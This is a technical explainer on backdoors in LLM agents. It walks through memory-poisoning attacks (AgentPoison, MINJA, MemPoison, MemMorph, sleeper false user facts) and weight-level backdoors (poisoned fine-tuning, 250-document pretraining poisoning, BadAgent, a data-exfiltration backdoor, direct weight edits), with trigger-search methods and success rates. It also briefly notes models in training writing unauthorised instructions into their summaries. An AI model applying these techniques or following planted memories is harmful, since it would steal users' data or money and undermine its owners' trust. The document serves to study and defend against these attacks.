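$$

where the first two terms are

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}(x) = -\frac{1}{N|Q|} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{q \in Q} \lVert E(q \oplus x) - c_n \rVert,
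\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{cpt}}(x) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \lVert E(q \oplus x) - \bar{E}(x) \rVert
$$

*Q* is a sample of ordinary requests, and *q* ⊕ *x* is a request *q* with the trigger *x* inserted. The points *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>*N*</sub> are the centres of the clusters that honest records form, and *Ē*(*x*) is the average embedding of the triggered requests. The uniqueness term, 𝓛<sub>uni</sub>, falls as triggered requests move away from the honest clusters. The compactness term, 𝓛<sub>cpt</sub>, falls as they move closer to one another, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The constraint on 𝓛<sub>tar</sub> requires the model to be likely to take the hidden action after reading the retrieved records, and the constraint on 𝓛<sub>coh</sub> requires the trigger to read like fairly natural text.

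Text consists of separate tokens, so the search cannot adjust a trigger smoothly. It starts from several plausible strings and uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would help. It then drops candidates that fail the constraints and keeps the best few for the next round.

Chen and colleagues planted 20 records among a driving agent's 23,000 past experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages, and 2 among 700 records for an agent that handles health records. The paper says that less than 0.1% of the records were poisoned, which is correct for the first two agents, but the share for the third is about 0.3%. On average, every retrieved record was poisoned in 81.2% of triggered trials, and the final harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6%. The abstract's attack success rate of more than 80% matches the first of these figures, not the rate of final harm. Performance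 on ordinary tasks fell by less than 1%.

Even 62.6% may overstate the poison's effect. In one test with Llama 3 on health records, retrieval succeeded every time and the agent took the planted action in 21.5% of trials, but the final harm occurred in 65.6%. Without an attack, the same agent got only 37.7% of its tasks right, so ordinary errors probably caused some of the harm.

When Chen and colleagues removed the uniqueness term, the retrieval rate for one version of the driving agent fell from 80.0% to 57.4%. Their attacker had two large advantages: it could plant records directly in the database, and it had a copy of the embedding model used for the search. The copy matters less, because triggers they found with one embedding model often worked with others.

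### Being written

An attacker without database access has to get the agent's own software to write the poisoned content into memory. Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which hostile content can reach memory. The easiest to picture is a conversation with the agent.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which the attacker sends only ordinary requests to an agent whose users all share one memory. The attacker chooses a term that a victim will use, such as a patient's ID number, and tries to make the agent fetch a second patient's prescription when the victim asks for the first patient's. The ID in the victim's request acts as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the request.

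The agent stores each request together with the reasoning it wrote in reply. The false reasoning must therefore come from the agent, which has no cause to write it when it reads an ordinary question. MINJA gets there gradually:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the first patient and adds a chain of statements suggesting that the data is now under the second patient's ID.
2. The agent writes a "bridging step", a line of reasoning that connects the first patient to the second, and then looks up the second patient. The harness saves the exchange.
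3. The attacker asks similar questions, each time with fewer of the added statements. The memory system retrieves the earlier exchanges as demonstrations, and the model imitates their reasoning with less prompting.
4. In the last round, the question contains no added statements at all, but the agent still writes the false reasoning. The harness stores the two together.

The shortening makes the poisoned records more likely to be retrieved, because the victim will ask a plain question and the records that resemble it most closely are those with plain questions. The agent's imitation of demonstrations helps the attacker both to produce the poisoned records and, later, to make the agent follow them.

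Across six test set-ups, the agent wrote the intended false reasoning for an average of 98.2% of the attack requests. It followed that reasoning for an average of 76.8% of the victims' requests, with averages ranging from 57.0% for patient IDs to 98.9% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed, except for the question-answering agents, which scored 10 points lower.

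The stores in these tests were small, starting with four records or none, and other users added only 30 to 50 clean requests per attack. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of clean requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on patient IDs fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, although it stayed above 80% on medications and shopping. A firm with several years of invoices would have far more clean records. Suppliers also usually can't make requests to the invoice agent, so MINJA is a more natural threat to a customer-service agent.

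A supplier could poison an agent's memory by sending it a document. In *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), the attacker hides false past successes in documentation that a data-analysis agent reads. The agent runs code from the document, and the code builds a memory store with 100 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned records present unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a validation check, as methods that have worked before.

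Without a trigger, the 10 poisoned records accounted for 23 of the 48 records retrieved on 12 ordinary requests, or 47.9%. The system searched by shared words as well as by embeddings and combined the results, so a poisoned record had to rank well in only one of the two searches.

That share is high, but it measures only retrieval. Srivastava and He did not count how often the agent then took the shortcut. The attacker's code also supplied the 100 ordinary records, so the poisoned records were never tested against a real history. And an agent that runs code from a stranger's document is already at risk, because the code could do harm without using memory.

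### Being rewritten

AgentPoison and MINJA work best when the memory system stores text verbatim, but many newer systems don't. Mem0, for example, uses a language model to extract the important facts from a conversation and updates existing entries as new facts come in.

Suppose an attacker sends a message that puts an unusual trigger word next to a new account number. The model that extracts memories from the message may drop the word as noise, paraphrase it, or save the word and the number as separate facts. In each case, a later request containing the word won't retrieve the account number. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe all three failures of the AgentPoison attack in *MemPoison*. The MINJA attack fails in a related way because extraction discards parts of its reasoning chain or splits the chain into separate entries.

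The MemPoison attack makes three changes:

- A connecting sentence makes the trigger and the false content depend on each other, so the extraction model is more likely to keep them together as one fact.
- The trigger resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to copy names exactly when they reword a text. During the search for a trigger, a model that recognises names scores the candidates.
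- As in AgentPoison, the search pulls triggered texts into a tight cluster and keeps that cluster away from honest records.

Wang and colleagues gave each agent 2,000 benign memory entries and then sent it one poisoned message. To make the comparison fair, they adapted AgentPoison to work through conversation as well. The table shows how often a personal assistant's answer to a triggered question followed the planted content.

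| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain storage, no rewriting | 72% | 45% | 99% |
| A-Mem | 31% | 26% | 89% |
| LangMem | 2% | 3% | 83% |
| Mem0 | 2% | 3% | 95% |

Rewriting was therefore a strong defence against the two older attacks, although it was designed to save space and improve recall. It protected poorly against an attacker who had planned for it, with MemPoison's rates between 77% and 94% for a medical and a financial agent on the three rewriting systems.

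The attack on the personal assistant with Mem0 never succeeded without the connecting sentence, but it still succeeded in 68% of trials without the resemblance to a name. Triggers of three tokens worked best because the extraction model reworded longer ones more often. The planted entry also survived normal upkeep, and the attack's success rate was still at least 90% after 40 more rounds of ordinary conversation, during which the system merged, updated or forgot entries.

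These rates are for answers to questions. The experiments did not test whether a planted entry would make an agent call a payment tool.

Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes Agent, an open-source agent in which a single model both answers requests and decides what to remember. The attack succeeded in every trial with three of the models, in 71% of trials with GPT-5.4 and in 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. But in the earlier set-up, where a separate memory system wrote the memories and Claude only answered requests, Claude followed the poison in 88% of trials. In Hermes, the poison reached memory in 20% of attempts with Claude, so more than half of the stored entries still worked. A firm that uses a cautious model to answer requests but a different model to write memories would lose most of the benefit of that caution.

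The attacker in this scenario must either share a memory with the victim or get the victim's agent to read a hostile document. Shared memories are becoming common in workplaces. The MemPoison paper gives the example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for Slack that serves all the members of a channel and builds up context about it. Anyone who is in the channel or takes over a member's account can add to that context.

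An attacker can also interfere before the final write. *MemForm* (2026) identifies five points where someone can influence how memories form, four of which concern how the system derives a memory from past experience.

### Being acted on

A record that reaches the context still has to influence the model. A record that plainly orders the agent to do something harmful may fail at this step, and a person reading through the memory store would notice it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MemMorph*, used records that contain no orders. They studied agents that must choose between a safe tool and a risky but legitimate one. For example, when a server fails, the agent can read the server's logs to find the cause or shut the server down immediately.

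The attacker plants three records: a technical fact or statistic, a description of a past incident, and a policy recommendation. They appear to come from independent sources, and together they make the risky tool look like the sensible choice. In the invoice agent's memory, these might be a figure on late-payment penalties, an account of a supplier who stopped deliveries, and a recommendation to pay first and check bank details later.

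Each record has three parts. It opens on the right topic, which helps the system retrieve the record. Next, a short label marks what follows as important, which makes the memory system less likely to cut it. The argument comes last. A search then rewords the argument one clause at a time to bring it closer to likely requests, using a local copy of the agent to check that the record still leads to the risky tool.

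The paper's headline success rate of 85.9% is the highest of thirty results across ten models and three benchmarks, the lowest of which was 50.5%. Claude Opus 4.1 produced the highest rate on one benchmark, with an attacker who could write directly to a store of 300 honest records. Rates were about 10 points lower on average when the attacker planted the poisoned records through conversation. When the store grew to 2,000 honest records, the rate dropped to 43.1%. All these figures count every choice of the risky tool, including any that the agent would have made without the poison.

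A July 2026 benchmark, also named *MemPoison* (2026), found a similar dilution. Increasing the history from 50 to 500 records lowered its measure of corrupted behaviour by 11 to 25 points, but 39% to 44% remained. A long honest history therefore helps at the retrieval step, but honest payments without the odd word do not refute a rule once the false records are in the context.

Variety among the three records also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the mixed set with three records of the same type, success fell from 78.6% to 59.4%. They attribute the drop to the persuasive effect of different kinds of evidence that agree. That probably explains part of it, but the system also retrieved the uniform records less often, in 81.5% of tasks instead of 93.8%. *MemIncept* similarly uses a set of harmless-looking requests that bias the agent only in combination.

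### Is it a backdoor without a trigger phrase?

MemMorph activates on any request within the target scenario and needs no special word, so it may not count as a backdoor.

By Matsuoka's formula, it can be, because "a server is failing" is a yes-or-no test on the agent's situation.

But the owner's tests are far more likely to include a server failure than a secret word. If the owner simulated ten server failures, an agent poisoned by MemMorph would probably shut down the server in several of them. The attack is hidden because its records look innocent, but the behaviour is easy to trigger.

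It therefore seems best to call MemMorph a backdoor only when its scenario is so rare or specific that the owner is unlikely to test it, and a "planted preference" otherwise. MemoryGraft's shortcuts are also better described as planted preferences. MINJA falls in between, because its trigger is an ordinary term but may matter to only one patient among thousands.

Testers can find a planted preference by testing the situations that matter most, but only if the agent has its real memory during the test, because a fresh copy with an empty memory store would pass.

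### A false fact about the user

An assistant's memory often contains facts about its user, such as preferences and current projects. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied an attack on this memory that they call sleeper memory poisoning. The user asks the assistant to read a web page, email or shared file, and hidden text in it leads the assistant to save a false statement about the user, such as that they like a certain brand or always want exported files sent to a certain address. The false statement has no effect until a relevant request comes up.

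The attacker in this study cannot see the memory, the system prompt or the later conversation. The attacker uses one language model to propose a template and a second to analyse why it failed, and repeats this to find wording that works across many documents. The attacker can also reword the false fact, without changing its meaning, to bring its embedding closer to those of requests the user is likely to make.

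Pulipaka and colleagues tested 700 pairs of documents and false facts. Of these, 200 were meant to affect the agent's actions and the rest its conversation. They measured writing to memory, retrieval and use separately. The table shows the results for actions when later requests were on a topic related to the false fact. Its two columns for writing compare an assistant that saves its own memories with one whose memories a separate program manages.

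| Model | Written by the assistant | Written by a separate manager | Retrieved | Used, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

The abstract's figure of 60% to 89% comes from the last column, so it leaves out attacks that failed earlier. For the whole chain, Pulipaka and colleagues report success in 3.0% to 66.0% of trials for actions and 41.0% to 73.9% for conversation, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiplying the three rates for an assistant that saves its own memories gives about 4%, close to the bottom of the range for actions. As with Claude Opus in Hermes Agent, nearly all of the protection came from the model's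 refusal to write the memory.

The topic of the later request made a large difference. When the request was unrelated to the false fact, the memory manager retrieved the fact in only 13% to 18% of action tests, and the whole chain succeeded in at most 5%. This limits the damage, but it also means the agent seems normal most of the time. A false fact is most dangerous where it looks like useful background, because the model can follow it and still appear to be doing what the user asked.

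The results depended on the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false fact aimed at conversation when the researchers ran it in a harness modelled on OpenAI's own assistant, but fewer in harnesses modelled on Claude or Gemini. A model's result in one product is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false fact in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. The researchers picked these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the counts aren't general success rates. They do show that the first step, getting the false fact saved, works on products that people use.

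### Summaries that carry instructions

Poisoned content can also survive in the summary that a harness keeps of a long or finished session. If the summary repeats a claim from a web page without naming the page, the next context contains the claim with no sign of where it came from.

In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that injected instructions can persist between sessions in Amazon Bedrock Agent, a service for building agents. In *When AI Remembers Too Much*, a victim's agent with its memory feature turned on opens a hostile web page, and text on the page manipulates the process that summarises the session. The service stores the attacker's instructions in the summary and adds them to the agent's prompts in later sessions. The attack was a proof of concept, and Unit 42 had not found it in use.

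An unauthorised instruction in an agent's summary may come from the agent itself rather than an attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in training had written such instructions into summaries passed to their next context.

### Attempts in actual use

The clearest field evidence concerns advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. Clicking one opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in by the link. Besides requesting a summary, the prompt instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first in future.

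Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools for the technique were available. Unlike the experiments with AgentPoison, MINJA or MemMorph, these were attempts by businesses to influence real users. The figures do not measure how many assistants saved the instruction or how many users then received biased advice.

The method resembles sleeper memory poisoning, with a standing preference and no secret trigger. At the firm with the invoice agent, it would probably bias the agent towards one supplier. This would be harder to notice than a missing payment because every invoice would be genuine and every payment would reach the right account.

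## How backdoors are trained into an agent's weights

In the remaining version of the invoice theft, the session and the memory store are both clean, and the hidden rule is in the model's weights. The model was trained on false payment records, but the firm received only the resulting weights, not the records.

### Training a conditional rule

Each fine-tuning example for an agent pairs a context with the output the model should produce, such as a payment request with the right tool call. The training software computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the desired output a low probability. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

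To plant a backdoor, an attacker mixes ordinary examples with poisoned ones, in which the request contains the trigger and the output is the hidden action. The loss then has two parts:

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D_{\text{clean}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(a \mid s)\big]}_{\text{clean task}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(s',a') \sim D_{\text{trig}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(a' \mid s')\big]}_{\text{triggered task}}
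$$

*D*<sub>clean</sub> contains ordinary situations *s* with the right action *a*, and *D*<sub>trig</sub> contains triggered situations *s*′ with the hidden action *a*′. The number *λ* is the weight of the second part. If the attacker simply puts *n* clean and *m* poisoned examples into one training set, *λ* equals *m*/*n*.

Suppose the invoice agent can pay only two accounts, the one on file and the attacker's, and *λ* is 1. The table shows the loss for four ways the model could behave, where "always" means with 99.9% probability.

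| Behaviour | Clean part | Triggered part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays the account on file | 0.001 | 6.908 | 6.909 |
| Always pays the attacker | 6.908 | 0.001 | 6.909 |
| Picks either account with equal probability | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Pays the attacker only if the word is present | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Training can bring the loss below 1.386 only by making the model's payments depend on the word, and this dependence is the backdoor. The two parts of the loss concern different requests, so in this idealised case the last behaviour has the lowest loss for any positive *λ*. A smaller *λ* slows the learning of the rule but doesn't change the behaviour the model ends up learning.

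Kandpal and colleagues used a mixture of this kind in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*. To preserve the model's other abilities, they also added a penalty that grows as the new weights move away from the original ones. The penalty also helped the backdoor work with prompts that were not used in training.

The clean examples limit the rule to requests that contain the trigger, as the honest payments do in a poisoned session. Nobody can find the trigger word or the account by reading the finished weights, though a person could find both by reading a poisoned session.

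### Where a backdoor can enter

The firm with the invoice agent probably didn't train its own model. Matsuoka points out that the original developer has the most control over a model but is not the only party who could plant a backdoor. There are several ways in:

- Pretraining data. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. An outsider can publish poisoned pages and hope that the developer collects them.
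- Fine-tuning data. Developers often get worked examples from contractors or public datasets, and a dishonest supplier can include poisoned ones.
- Adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains for a special purpose and distributes separately. A firm might download one for accounting and attach it to a clean model.
- Altered checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. People republish checkpoints after merging several models, compressing the numbers to save space ("quantization") or editing them directly, and each of these people can add a backdoor.

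With the last two, the attacker controls the whole training process, including the share of poisoned examples, whereas an outsider who poisons web pages controls only those pages.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) gives an economic reason to expect backdoored weights. Training a large model is so expensive that most people reuse somebody else's, so one compromised model can reach many users. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a poisoned model from a model file that contains malware. Malware scanners look for malicious code, but a poisoned model has only learned a conditional instruction, so finding its trigger requires other methods.

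*Malice in Agentland*, a 2026 conference paper by researchers at ServiceNow and several universities, describes another way to put a backdoor into an agent's weights, through the environment in which the agent works. If a firm fine-tunes a model on its own agent's logs, and those logs contain two false payments, the fine-tuning could turn an in-context backdoor into one in the weights. Deleting the logs afterwards would not remove the backdoor.

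A firm's own fine-tuning might also strengthen a backdoor already in the model. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation of the victim's later fine-tuning to optimise a poisoned model. Before that fine-tuning, the model behaved much like a clean one and could evade existing detectors. Afterwards, the backdoor worked reliably.

### How many poisoned documents pretraining needs

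Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data to plant a backdoor. For a large model, even 0.1% would be an impractical amount of text to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest of these was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other 36, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

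Each poisoned document consisted of a piece of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then random tokens, so the hidden action was to produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 corresponds to noticeably degraded text.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200, but it did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

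The two-part loss suggests why the number of poisoned documents might matter more than their percentage. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they provide almost no evidence against the rule, just as honest payments without the odd word don't refute the rule in a poisoned session. The comparison is imperfect because clean and poisoned text train the same weights. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German when it saw the trigger.

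Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the backdoor's success rate, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The same held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

The 250 web pages that were enough to make a model produce gibberish may not be enough to make an agent steal. Gibberish is about the simplest hidden action, since any nonsense counts as success. A false payment needs the right tool, valid arguments and one particular account number. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, and name agents as a subject for future work.

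The 250-document study also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoors in the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments survived safety training, but they weren't planted during pretraining. The 250-document result does undermine the idea that large models are safe because their training data dilutes the poison.

### Triggers in requests, tool results and reasoning

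An agent offers more places for a trigger than a chatbot does, and more behaviour to alter. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, studied agents that alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation, which is the result of the action. For an agent like this, the triggered part of the loss covers every step of a poisoned run:

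$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta\big(ta_i \mid q,\, ta_{<i},\, o_{<i}\big)\right]
$$

Here *q* is the user's request, *ta*<sub>*i*</sub> is the thought and action at step *i*, and *o*<sub><*i*</sub> are the observations before that step. *π*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the model's probability of producing that thought and action. The observations come from the environment, so the attacker doesn't train the model to produce them. But the attacker can choose which steps to poison, which gives three attacks.

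In a query attack, the trigger is in the user's request, like the odd word in the invoice example. In an observation attack, the request is clean and the trigger arrives in a tool result. The invoice agent might work normally until it opens a PDF containing the word, then change the account number. In a thought attack, the backdoor changes the agent's intermediate steps but leaves the final result correct. The agent might pay the right supplier the right amount but look up the exchange rate through the attacker's service, so the attacker could read the details of every foreign invoice.

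Yang and colleagues tested a query attack and an observation attack on a shopping agent built on Llama 2 7B. In the query attack, a request for sneakers made the agent search only for Adidas products. In the observation attack, the agent searched normally but chose Adidas whenever the results included it. The agent's training data contained about 350 clean shopping examples, as well as examples of other tasks.

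| Poisoned examples | Share of shopping examples | Success through the request | Success through the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

The clean model in the first row already chose Adidas 9% of the time, so five poisoned examples added only eight points to the observation attack's success rate. Triggers in observations were harder to learn throughout. Still, a few dozen examples were enough to change what an agent bought, a much more specific effect than making it produce gibberish.

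With 50 poisoned examples, the agents still completed about 90% of the sneaker tasks, slightly more than the clean model did, so an owner who checked only whether the agent had placed an order would not have noticed the attack. But the agents' average reward, a score for the quality of the purchase, fell from 65 to 48 in the query attack and from 64 to 40 in the observation attack.

For the thought attack, the researchers trained a different agent to prefer one of three translation tools. As they raised the share of translation examples that used this tool, the agent called it more often, and it still completed tasks about as well as a clean agent. A test that checks only final answers can't detect this attack.

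"Sneakers" is an ordinary word, so customers would set off the backdoor without knowing it. Yang and colleagues see this as a greater social danger than a secret trigger that only the attacker uses. An ordinary trigger word also makes the behaviour easier to find, because a tester of a shopping agent might well ask for sneakers. This backdoor is the weight-level counterpart of the preferences that MemMorph plants in memory.

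In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained agents to take hidden actions that were more openly harmful. An agent that managed an operating system downloaded a malicious file when the user's command contained a trigger. They call this an active attack, because the attacker must be able to give the agent commands. In their passive attacks, the trigger was in the environment. A web-browsing agent clicked a hidden button on a page, and a shopping agent bought a particular product when it appeared in a shop.

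The experiments used three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters and two methods that train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Attack success rates were between 85% and 100%, and the agents never performed the hidden action in tests without the trigger. Training an adapter is therefore enough to create such a backdoor.

These rates come from experiments in which half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. That share is realistic for someone who trains and publishes a model, but not for an outsider who slips a few examples into a dataset. *BadAgent* also compares smaller amounts of poison, but the labels are hard to interpret because the results for a ratio of "100%" are identical to those of the main experiment, in which the ratio was 50%. At the lowest ratio, labelled 20%, the attack on the operating-system agent succeeded in 35% of trials with one training method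 and 100% with the other. The success rates for this agent are all multiples of five, which suggests a test set of only about twenty cases.

The researchers then fine-tuned the backdoored models again on clean data, as a cautious buyer might. The attack's success rates stayed between 90% and 100%. On the operating-system task, the average rose from 98.3% to 100% when the second round of training changed the same layers as the attack, and fell to 96.7% when it changed different ones. This isn't surprising, since clean data contains no examples of what the agent should do when the trigger appears, so the loss doesn't penalize the backdoored behavior.

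### A model that leaks what it remembers

The backdoor in Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, makes an agent steal information. Their attack, Back-Reveal, starts with an attacker who fine-tunes an open model for a particular field, such as advice for people who care for dementia patients, and publishes it. A user downloads the model and runs it in a harness that has a tool for reading the user's stored details and another for searching the web. The attack then works as follows:

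1. The user asks a question that contains a combination of one to five ordinary words from the field.
2. The model calls the memory tool, as a helpful assistant might, and receives details such as the user's name, email address and location.
3. The model encodes these details and puts them into the address of a web request that resembles a search. It can make a genuine search at the same time.
4. The attacker's server records the details and returns relevant information, which the model uses in a helpful answer.

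The server can also steer the conversation through its reply. If the attacker doesn't yet know the user's internet provider, the server might reply that connection quality varies by provider, which could lead the agent to ask the user which one they use.

Zhang and Pei trained three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each of three fields, they chose 50 combinations of trigger words and generated 2,500 poisoned examples per combination, or 125,000 per field, then added clean examples. Training took about eight hours per model on four data-centre graphics processors. This is far more poisoned data than the 50 examples in the shopping experiment, but an attacker can generate it with another model.

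The models read the memory and then contacted the attacker's server in 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered trials. Their scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%. On 5,000 general questions, the backdoor activated in about 1% of cases when the trigger was a single word and in at most 0.3% when it was two or more. But few general questions concern live streaming or dementia care, so this result doesn't show how often the backdoor would activate on a question from the trigger's field that contained only some of the trigger words.

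Zhang and Pei combined the success rates of the separate steps to calculate how much an attacker could learn over several turns. They did not observe this in real conversations, and they describe the results as an upper bound because the calculation assumes a user who keeps answering the agent's questions.

The attack also needs a harness that lets one agent read private data and contact any web address. The invoice agent could leak the firm's bank details this way if it had a general web tool. If its harness allowed connections only to the bank and the firm's own systems, the same weights could still produce the request, but the harness would block it.

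### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can change a model's file doesn't have to train it. A toy version of the invoice model shows the principle. Let *t* be 1 if the request contains the odd word and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker finds an unused neuron and sets its weights so that its output is

$$
h = \max(0,\; t - 0.5)
$$

The attacker then connects the neuron to the model's output so that it adds 20*h* to the log-odds of the attacker's account. Without the word, *h* is 0 and nothing changes. With the word, *h* is 0.5 and the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the odds of paying the attacker were 1 to 1,000, the word raises them to about 22 to 1.

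In a real language model, no single number is 1 exactly when a certain word is present, so it is hard to find a change that responds to the trigger and leaves everything else alone. Earlier methods needed specialised procedures for this. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) describes several of them. BadEdit, from 2024, adapted techniques for correcting individual facts in a model. Lazarus, published by Microsoft researchers in November 2026, reprograms a small number of dormant neurons so that an agent takes malicious actions when a trigger appears.

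In their own study, also from November 2026, Wang, Lu and Li tested whether a general-purpose language model could edit a backdoor into a classifier's weights by itself. They gave five models the weights of a small classifier and a description of the intended backdoor. The editing model could inspect and change the weights, but it had no examples of the task and could not run the classifier or compute gradients. The classifiers recognised handwritten digits, photographs or the topics of news articles. The news classifier was a Qwen language model with 500 million parameters.

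| Editing model | Attack success, digits | Attack success, photographs | Attack success, news | Clean accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 0.9% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 69.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 91.6% |

Accuracy on photographs was 92.0% before the edits. DeepSeek's edit worked as an attack but damaged the classifier so badly that an owner would probably notice. GPT-6 Astra was the only editor that succeeded on all three classifiers. It changed six numbers in the digit classifier. In the Qwen model, it changed 0.02% of the weights, and clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.5%. Ordinary training on poisoned data also reached a 100% success rate on the Qwen model, but changed nearly every weight.

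The study shows that planting a backdoor may soon take little expertise, but it did not test an attack on an agent. The Qwen model only chose among four news categories and made no tool calls. The trigger word always came at the end of the article, so the edit may not work if the word is elsewhere. Wang, Lu and Li also lack complete records of the editing attempts, so their results don't show how often such a request succeeds.

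A firm that inspects every training example can still receive a backdoored model if someone edits the weights directly after training. Comparing the weights with the original developer's release would show that they had changed, but not whether the change was malicious.

### When a backdoored model reads clean examples

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* describes a backdoor that the attacker trains into the model's weights. The "in-context learning" in the title refers to how the victim uses the model. The victim's demonstrations are clean, so replacing them would not remove the backdoor.

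When a model is used this way, the attacker doesn't know what prompt the victim will write, so Kandpal and colleagues tested their backdoors with prompt formats that the fine-tuning had not included, each with four demonstrations. On film reviews, the average success rate was 48% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 99% for one with 2.7 billion and 100% for one with 6 billion. The largest model followed the hidden rule in more than 90% of trials with each of twelve unfamiliar prompts.

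Other tasks gave weaker results. On a task with fourteen categories, the success rates were 2%, 9% and 81%. The backdoors also damaged some unrelated abilities. After the attack on film reviews, the largest model's score for translating German into English fell by more than half, enough for a user who needed translations to notice.

Prompts that gave higher accuracy on clean reviews also tended to give the backdoor a higher success rate. A developer who tried several prompts and kept the most accurate one would therefore probably have chosen one of those with which the backdoor worked most often.

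Fine-tuning on ordinary text removed this backdoor more easily than clean data removed the one in *BadAgent*. After 500 steps on a collection of books, the success rate for the 2.7-billion-parameter model fell from 97% to 6%, the same as for a model without a backdoor. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles reduced it only to 37%. The two studies differ in their models, tasks and training methods, so neither result establishes a general rule about weight-level backdoors.

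Demonstrations in the prompt could also weaken a backdoor in the weights. When Kandpal and colleagues inserted the trigger into the demonstrations but kept the correct labels, the backdoor's success rate fell, and it fell further as more demonstrations contained the trigger. Contradicting payment records weaken the rule in a poisoned session in a similar way. The effect was stronger in smaller models, which suggests that larger ones rely more on their training and less on the prompt. This defence is limited because the user has to know the trigger to write the demonstrations.

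## Testing an agent and reading the success rates

Before the invoice agent handles real money, the firm can poison a copy of it and count how often the attack works. The result shows how easily someone could poison the agent through its context or memory. It doesn't show whether someone already has, or whether the weights came with a backdoor, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to set it off.

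### The procedure

1. Fix the system. Record the versions of the harness, the model and the memory system, including the retrieval settings and any separate model that writes memories. Replace the payment tool with one that logs calls but moves no money.
2. Fill the memory with a realistic history and measure clean accuracy. Also count how often the agent pays a wrong account by mistake, since those errors would otherwise look like successful attacks.
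3. Insert one poisoned item by a route that a real attacker has. For the invoice agent, this could be a supplier's PDF that the agent reads during an ordinary job.
4. Run later tasks in new sessions, some with the trigger and some without it.
5. Score what the agent does as well as what it writes. For each task, record whether the poison was in the store, whether it reached the context and whether the agent acted on it.

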